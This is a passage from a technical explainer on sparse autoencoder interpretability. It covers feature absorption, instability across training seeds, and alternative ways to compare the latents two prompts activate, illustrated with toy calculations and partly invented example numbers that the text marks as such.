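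Cao and colleagues compared their tree dictionaries with Matryoshka and TopK dictionaries at layer 5 of GPT-2 small. With about 24,000 latents and an L0 of 32 to 80, the tree dictionaries absorbed about as little as the Matryoshka ones and reconstructed activations better than both other types. With 6,000 latents, the tree dictionaries absorbed less than the Matryoshka ones, but the difference mostly disappeared at larger sizes. The tree dictionaries also left more latents permanently inactive than the others did. These measurements are the designers' own, and the comparisons cover one layer of one small model.

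The same tests included Matching Pursuit, a 2025 design that chooses latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. It had the best reconstruction of the four designs but absorbed more than TopK. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports absorption scores for a new design, but its stricter settings make them hard to compare with the others.

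Even a design with little absorption can activate a general latent on a prompt that doesn't involve its concept. In one tree dictionary, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" did. A prompt about an election and one about tomorrow's weather could then share the "time" latent, and Jaccard overlap would count it in full, however weakly it fired.

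### Training the same dictionary again

Even with the same data, width, sparsity and design, two training runs can produce different latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. Every run used the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if its decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one of that run's decoder columns.

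The average latent recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Just over half of the latents were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. Other designs gave different proportions. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures:

| Dictionary | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
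|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

More training didn't eliminate the problem. The unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens.

Unstable latents fire on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Multiplying these rates by the number of latents in each group suggests that, of the 64 latents active on a typical token, about 38 are stable and only three are unstable. Most of the other 23 recur in some runs but not in others. The unstable latents also contributed little to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for the difference in frequency, and still did less damage. But Jaccard overlap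 gives every active latent the same weight, however little it contributes to the reconstruction.

A latent's label gives some indication of whether the latent is stable. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of labels for unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of labels for stable ones. After seeing examples of each group, GPT-5 sorted 100 labels into the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy. The published examples of unstable latents include ones for words that begin with "Tor" and "wr", while the stable examples include one for words that begin with L.

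This pattern suggests how a new seed could change a comparison. Latents for short letter sequences often absorb first letters. If one run has a latent for words that begin with "Tor" and another doesn't, the "starts with T" latent may not fire on "Toronto" in the first run but fire in the second. Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test for absorption, so this is a conjecture.

Training with a different random seed can also produce spurious differences without any absorption. The unstable latents in different runs spanned much the same directions, even though the individual latents didn't match. To show how this can happen, the team built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Training recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of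 directions can describe the same plane.

Suppose two prompts have components in the same plane, at 40 and 60 degrees, and only the nearest latent fires. A dictionary with latents at 0, 50 and 100 degrees assigns both prompts to the latent at 50, while one with latents at 25 and 75 degrees assigns them to different latents. Whether the prompts share a latent therefore depends on the dictionary, and neither dictionary is clearly wrong.

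High recurrence isn't evidence against absorption, because training may produce the same absorbed solution each time. ReLU dictionaries were the most reproducible in this study, yet they had the worst absorption scores in the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues. Among TopK dictionaries, lowering $k$ made latents more reproducible, although the greater sparsity usually increases absorption.

The matching rule could also miss absorption entirely. In the toy model, absorption changes the main latent's encoder but not its decoder column, so comparing decoder columns would show no change in that latent. The specific latent's decoder column does change, from $d_2$ to the direction of $d_1 + d_2$, but the cosine between these is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, just above the limit of 0.7. By this rule, a dictionary with no absorption and one with full absorption would have the same latents, even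 though they would produce different active sets on "short".

Combining training runs can reduce seed dependence. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary of the original size from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and contained fewer unstable latents. They didn't publish an absorption score for it, and this selection would also keep any absorption that recurs across dictionaries.

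### Repeating the comparison across dictionaries

A researcher who finds a difference with one dictionary can test how far it depends on that dictionary by repeating the comparison with others. The prompts, the layer and the token positions stay fixed, and the procedure could be as follows:

1. Choose dictionaries that vary in one respect at a time, with at least two widths, two levels of sparsity and two designs, one of them Matryoshka. If possible, add a second seed. The dictionaries from Karvonen and colleagues suit this because the team trained them to be directly comparable.
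2. Find the main latent for the concept again in each dictionary, for example with a one-latent probe. Latent 6510 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 6510 in another.
3. Record whether that latent fires on each prompt, and how often it fires on control prompts that lack the concept.
4. When comparing total overlaps, also compute the overlap of unrelated prompts in each dictionary, because L0 and the share of general latents affect both.

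For the prompts that end in "short" and "snake", the results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Dictionary | Fires on "short" | Fires on "snake" | Fires on words without S |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 65,000 latents, L0 of 40 | No | Yes | 1% |
| TopK, 16,000 latents, L0 of 40 | No | Yes | 1% |
| TopK, 65,000 latents, L0 of 320 | Yes | Yes | 12% |
| Matryoshka, 65,000 latents, L0 of 40 | Yes | Yes | 1% |

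The difference disappears in the last two dictionaries. The TopK result at an L0 of 320 is weak evidence that the activation for "short" contains the concept, because that latent also fires on many words that don't begin with S. The Matryoshka result is better evidence, because its latent fires on both prompts and rarely on the controls. It also suggests that a different latent represents the concept in the sparse TopK dictionaries. This would make absorption a likely explanation, though a narrowly missed activation threshold could also explain the difference.

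A difference can also vanish because a dictionary is too coarse to show it. For example, a dictionary of 4,000 latents may have only one latent for law, so a prompt about tax law and a prompt about contract law could activate the same latents even though the model represents the two subjects differently. A vanished difference is therefore the strongest evidence of absorption when a general latent that was missing from one prompt starts firing there, and the weakest when two specific latents merge into one.

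A difference that appears in every dictionary is harder to explain away, but it may still come from absorption. Suppose that absorption affects 30 per cent of S words in each of several dictionaries. The chance that all of them miss a particular word depends on how far they miss the same words:

| Number of dictionaries | Misses are independent | Every dictionary misses the same words |
|---|---|---|
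| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 30% |

Five dictionaries would almost rule out absorption if their misses were independent, but the more the misses coincide, the less the extra dictionaries add. The misses probably overlap considerably, though not completely. The dictionaries learn from the same model and often from the same text, so a common word such as "short" is likely to get its own latent in most of them. The standard designs also share an incentive to use one latent where two would be more faithful. Varying the design helps more than adding seeds, because a Matryoshka or tree dictionary changes that incentive. But the general latent can still be missing if the "short" and "starts with S" latents enter at the same Matryoshka level or belong to different branches of a tree.

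When several dictionaries show the same difference between two prompts, the difference may be real or may come from absorption that all the dictionaries share. To tell which, the researcher has to return to the activations and run the probe and ablation tests on both prompts.

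## Comparisons that absorption disturbs less

Jaccard overlap treats any two different latents as unrelated, so it misses a shared concept when the main latent represents it in one prompt and an absorbing latent represents it in the other. Researchers can instead compare what the active latents add to the reconstruction, count related latents as partial or full matches, or edit the activation and observe the model's output. Each alternative lacks some information that a list of shared latents provides.

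The examples use the same two prompts, ending in "short" and "snake". Each activation is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, $d_1$ for "starts with S" and either $d_2$ for "short" or $d_3$ for "snake". Latent $i$ has value $f_i$ and a unit-length decoder column $w_i$. A "short" latent that has fully absorbed the parent therefore has the column $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and fires at $\sqrt{2}$.

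### Adding up contributions to a concept

A researcher who wants to know about one concept can train a probe for it and add up what every active latent contributes along the probe direction $p$:

$$C(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w_i \cdot p)$$

Karvonen and colleagues use the same products in their absorption score, but they divide the positive ones between main and absorbing latents. Comparing two prompts requires only the total, including any negative contributions. If the dictionary has absorbed "starts with S" into the "short" latent but not the "snake" latent, the "short" latent contributes $\sqrt{2} \times 1/\sqrt{2} = 1$ in the first prompt and the main latent contributes 1 in the second, so the totals are equal even though the prompts share no latent.

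To decide whether a total is high enough to indicate the concept, the researcher needs to know its usual range on words with and without the concept. In the earlier invented test, the listed latents contributed 7.2 on "short" and 8.3 on "snake". If words starting with S typically score between 6 and 10 and other words between −1 and 2, both prompts clearly carry the concept.

The method needs a separate probe for each concept and makes little use of the dictionary. The sum equals the projection of the reconstruction onto $p$, without the decoder's constant offset, so it differs from a direct probe reading only by that offset and the reconstruction error. The dictionary adds the breakdown, which shows that "short" supplies the direction in one prompt and the main latent in the other.

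### Comparing reconstructions

Without a particular concept in mind, a researcher can take the inner product of the two reconstructions. With the constant offset $b$ removed, it is a sum over every pair of latents:

$$(\hat{x}_A - b)\cdot(\hat{x}_B - b) = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x_A)\,f_j(x_B)\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

An inner product of the latent values alone would keep only the terms where $i = j$. With the other terms, different latents count as a partial match when their columns point in similar directions.

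Two latents are enough to show why this matters. Suppose that prompt A activates only the "short" latent, which has absorbed the parent, and that prompt B ends in an S word without its own latent and activates only the main latent. The Jaccard overlap is zero. But the columns have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the inner product is

$$\sqrt{2} \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 1$$

A dictionary with separate latents gives the same result, because the main latent fires at 1 in both prompts. Absorption doesn't change the reconstructions, so it can't change their inner product.

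Dividing the dot product of the two reconstructions by their lengths gives their cosine similarity, which is easier to compare across prompts but doesn't identify what the prompts share. Strong directions can also dominate it. For example, if the activations for "short" and "snake" both contain the same unrelated direction at strength 5, their cosine is 26/27, or 0.96. If the second word began with another letter, the cosine would still be 25/27, or 0.93.

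A researcher can recover some of the detail by listing the pairs of latents that contribute most to the sum. However, two prompts with 20 active latents each produce 400 pairs between them, and most of the columns overlap slightly by chance. In a model with 2,304-dimensional activations, if every latent has the value 1 and the columns point in random directions, these chance overlaps add up to about 0.4 in either direction, compared with 1 for a single shared latent.

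If the dictionary reconstructs the activations well, the result is also nearly the same as comparing the activations directly. In the category experiment by Bolik and colleagues, comparing activations directly did at least as well as Jaccard overlap, and the two measures ranked the members of a category similarly but not identically. Direct comparison also avoids reconstruction error, which can hide a concept that the dictionary failed to encode. But it loses the named features that were the reason for using a dictionary.

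The two kinds of measure diverged in an experiment on images. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained a TopK dictionary on CLIP's image vectors. They then trained CLIP further to classify images, with a penalty for changing those vectors. Afterwards, a standard measure of how similarly two models arrange the same images gave 1.00, but the overlap between active latents was only 0.67. The team concludes that the model had changed which features it used. Small changes that reorder latents near the TopK cutoff could also lower the overlap, and we can't tell from these two numbers which explanation is right.

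### Grouping related latents

A researcher who wants to keep the latents can treat a main latent and its known absorbing latents as one group, which is active if any of them fires. If a "starts with S" group contains the main latent and the "short" latent, both prompts activate it, and the shared concept reappears in the overlap between their feature sets.

Merging latents usually means replacing each one with its group, but this discards information. When the dictionary has absorbed the parent into both "short" and "snake", each prompt activates only the merged group, so the overlap rises from 0 to 1 even though the words differ. It is better to keep the specific latents and add the group to each active set. The sets are then {S group, "short"} and {S group, "snake"}, and their overlap is 1/3, the same as without absorption.

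Adding the group can still produce false agreement when an absorbing latent also fires on words without the concept. If the group includes latent 2108, which responds to "st" anywhere in a token, "RestController" and "snake" appear to share a first letter. Merging groups that share a latent can also mix different concepts. If the "short" latent has absorbed both "starts with S" and "words for size", merging every group that contains it would put "snake" and "tall" together. A researcher can prevent both errors by counting the group as active only when its latents contribute enough along the probe direction, but that again requires a probe.

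An incomplete group of latents only partly corrects for absorption. If 26 latents account for half of the absorbed tokens for a letter, adding only those 26 to the group would halve the absorption rate. If the rate were 30 per cent and absorption affected each prompt independently, the share of pairs in which at least one prompt is missing the parent feature would fall from 51 to 28 per cent.

Finding the groups without labels is harder. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for comparing decoder columns instead of encoders, because the encoder mainly controls when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it adds. Absorption strengthens this argument because it makes the encoders of the main and absorbing latents less similar and their decoder columns more similar.

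A high decoder cosine between two latents usually indicates that they fire together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents. For pairs with a cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity explained 87 per cent of the variation in activation similarity. Full absorption is an exception, because the parent and absorbing latents never fire together. Real absorbing latents also align so weakly with the parent's direction that a cutoff low enough to include them would admit many unrelated latents.

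Another option is to group latents by the contexts in which they fire. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each latent by the model's activations at the tokens where it fires most strongly, then cluster latents whose collections of activations are close together. They aim to simplify diagrams of how a model reaches an answer, such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and on that example their groups resembled ones made by hand. Two latents can belong to the same group without ever firing on the same token, which a method must allow in order to handle absorption. But the contexts of a "short" latent may be closer to those of "brief" or "long" than to those of other S words, so the method might group it by meaning rather than by first letter.

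### Matching latents by optimal transport

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two latents belong together, whereas optimal transport allows partial matches. Optimal transport treats each set of latents as material spread over several places, and finds the way to turn one set into the other with the least total movement, counting both how much material moves and how far. Similar latents count as close together, and one latent's material can go to several destinations.

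*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* uses this method to compare two dictionaries trained on the same layer of a model. Both dictionaries process the same tokens. Each latent's share of the material is its share of the total energy, where energy means the average squared activation. The cost of moving material from latent $j$ in one dictionary to latent $k$ in the other is

$$c_{jk} = 2\left(1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}\right)$$

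where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. The cost is 0 if the two latents' values are always proportional and 2 if they never fire together. A further term, with weight $\varepsilon$, spreads the material more widely and makes the best plan unique.

The paper derives the plan for splitting and absorption in simplified models. In splitting, one latent in the first dictionary corresponds to several in the second, each of which fires on a separate part of the original latent's inputs. If a lowercase latent has 80 per cent of the energy of "starts with L" and a capital latent has the rest, the plan sends 80 per cent of the general latent's material to the lowercase latent and 20 per cent to the capital latent. No other plan is possible, because those two latents are the only destinations and their sizes are fixed.

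The absorption model compares a separate dictionary with a fully absorbed one, again with the parent's strength a fixed multiple of the child's. With the numbers from the original toy experiment, the best plan is:

| Latent in the separate dictionary | Energy | Moved to the remaining main latent | Moved to the absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| "short" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

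The plan sends a fifth of the "starts with S" material to the absorbing latent. A fifth of the parent's energy also occurs on inputs with the child, so the plan recovers the amount of absorption without labels. The proof covers only these four latents, and the two shares match exactly only as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. In a full dictionary, the plan could also send this material to thousands of other latents.

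The result also depends on the definition of cost. The paper gives an example in which cost depends on how removing each latent changes the model's output. The parent raises the output, the child lowers it, and the parent is twice as strong. The absorbing latent therefore raises the output, whereas the original child latent lowers it. The lowest-cost plan now sends as much of the child's material as possible to the remaining main latent, and the share sent to the absorbing latent no longer measures absorption.

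The paper's main experiments compare dictionaries trained from different starting weights and don't test the absorption result on a trained dictionary. In one partial match from these experiments, two latents from different runs on a very small language model both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75 per cent of the first latent's material to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of what the second received. The second latent apparently covers more than the first, which a single similarity score would not show.

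In the same model, the matching error between two dictionaries was about 2.6 per cent higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. With ten training runs for each of three larger models, the confidence intervals for this difference included zero.

### Using transport on two prompts

In those experiments, both dictionaries processed the same tokens from each topic. When comparing two prompts in one dictionary, the weights carry over easily, because each latent's energy is its squared value on that prompt, but the costs don't, because they depend on whether two latents fire on the same tokens. After full absorption, the main latent and the "short" latent never fire on the same token, so their similarity is zero and the cost between them is 2, the same as for unrelated latents. The method finds absorption between two dictionaries because the main latent in the *other* dictionary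 still fires on "short".

Measures based on the model's output have the same problem, since removing a latent from a token where it isn't active doesn't change the output. Of the paper's three similarity measures, only the cosine between decoder columns can detect the relationship within a single dictionary.

Morelli and colleagues used transport to compare the active latents for an image before and after further training of CLIP. They weighted each latent by its activation and set the transport cost between two latents to one minus their decoder cosine. They then used the resulting distance as a training penalty. It matched a simpler penalty on newly active latents in ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but gave lower average accuracy on shifted versions of the test. This shows that the distance is practical to compute, but does not show that it tracks shared concepts.

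On "short" and "snake", the transport cost without absorption is 0.50. The main latent matches itself at no cost, and the two word latents match each other at a cost of 1 for half of the material. If only "short" has absorbed the parent, its latent has to match both the main latent and the "snake" latent:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.65$$

If both words have absorbed it, their two latents have a cosine of 0.5 and the transport cost returns to 0.50. Absorption therefore still affects transport, but much less than it affects Jaccard overlap, which falls from 1/3 to 0 in both cases.

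The toy example probably makes transport look better than it would on a real dictionary. Latents 6510 and 1085 have cosines of about 0.6 and 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. If their columns have nothing else in common, the cosine between them is only about 0.07, so transport uses a distance of 0.93 between them instead of 1. An inner product handles this case better because it multiplies the cosine by both activations, and latent 1085's strong activation makes up for its weak alignment.

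### Removing the concept from both prompts

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects on the model's output. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* constructs two decoder columns that have a cosine of 0.98 but opposite effects. One column is a shared vector plus a second vector a tenth as long, and the other is the shared vector minus that second vector. Their effects are opposite because the later computation depends only on the second vector. The paper also constructs perpendicular columns with identical effects.

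A causal comparison measures the effects directly. The researcher removes the concept's direction from the activation in each prompt,

$$x' = x - (x \cdot p)\,p$$

lets the model continue, and compares the changes in output. For first letters, the output could be the lead of the correct letter over the average wrong one. This edit applies to the activation itself, so it doesn't matter which latent supplied the direction.

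Suppose the lead falls by 6.0 for "short" and 5.7 for "snake", but by only 0.3 when the researcher subtracts a random direction of the same size. This is evidence that the answer depends on the same direction in both prompts. Comparing the changes across all output tokens would strengthen the evidence, because one score can fall by the same amount in both prompts while the rest of the output changes differently. The researcher should also replace the component with its average value on words that don't begin with S, since removing it entirely might produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes.

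Removing the direction can have similar effects on two prompts even if the model uses different circuits, or chains of internal steps, to process them. In the experiments by Chanin and colleagues, attention carries first-letter information to the final token. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, and one head might move the information for "short" while another moves it for "snake". Removing the direction before that step could lower the score by the same amount in both cases. The earlier steps could also differ, since one prompt might contain the word "short" while another leads the model to infer it from "the opposite of long". To test for a shared circuit, the researcher would have to intervene on the individual heads and layers that produce or use the direction.

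A difference in ablation effects is also unreliable evidence of a difference in representation. If the second prompt includes an instruction to answer "S", removing the direction may barely change the answer even though the model represents the concept as strongly as in the first prompt. Like any ablation test, the method also requires an output that depends on the concept.

### One pair under every measure

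The table applies each measure to "short" and "snake" under three versions of the dictionary. The causal result is invented, and the other values follow from the toy model:

| Measure | No absorption | Absorbed in "short" only | Absorbed in both | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | This dictionary assigns some of the same latents to both prompts |
| Contribution along the probe direction | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Both reconstructions contain "starts with S" |
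| Cosine of reconstructions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The activations are similar overall, as far as the dictionary captures them |
| Overlap with latents merged | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | Both prompts activate the group, but differences within it disappear |
| Overlap with the group added | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | A latent known to carry the concept fires in both prompts |
| Transport cost, decoder cosines | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | The active latents have partly similar directions |
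| Fall in the lead of "S" when the direction is removed | 6.0 and 5.7 | 6.0 and 5.7 | 6.0 and 5.7 | The answer depends on the same direction in both prompts |

The group-added overlap is stable here only because the researcher knows exactly which latents have absorbed the parent. The probe contributions, the cosine and the causal result don't depend on that knowledge.

Repeating the comparison in several dictionaries is most useful for the overlap and transport measures, which depend on how a dictionary divides the activation. The probe contributions and the cosine should change only with reconstruction error. If they differ substantially between dictionaries, at least one dictionary fails to reconstruct something relevant, and the researcher should compare the original activations instead.
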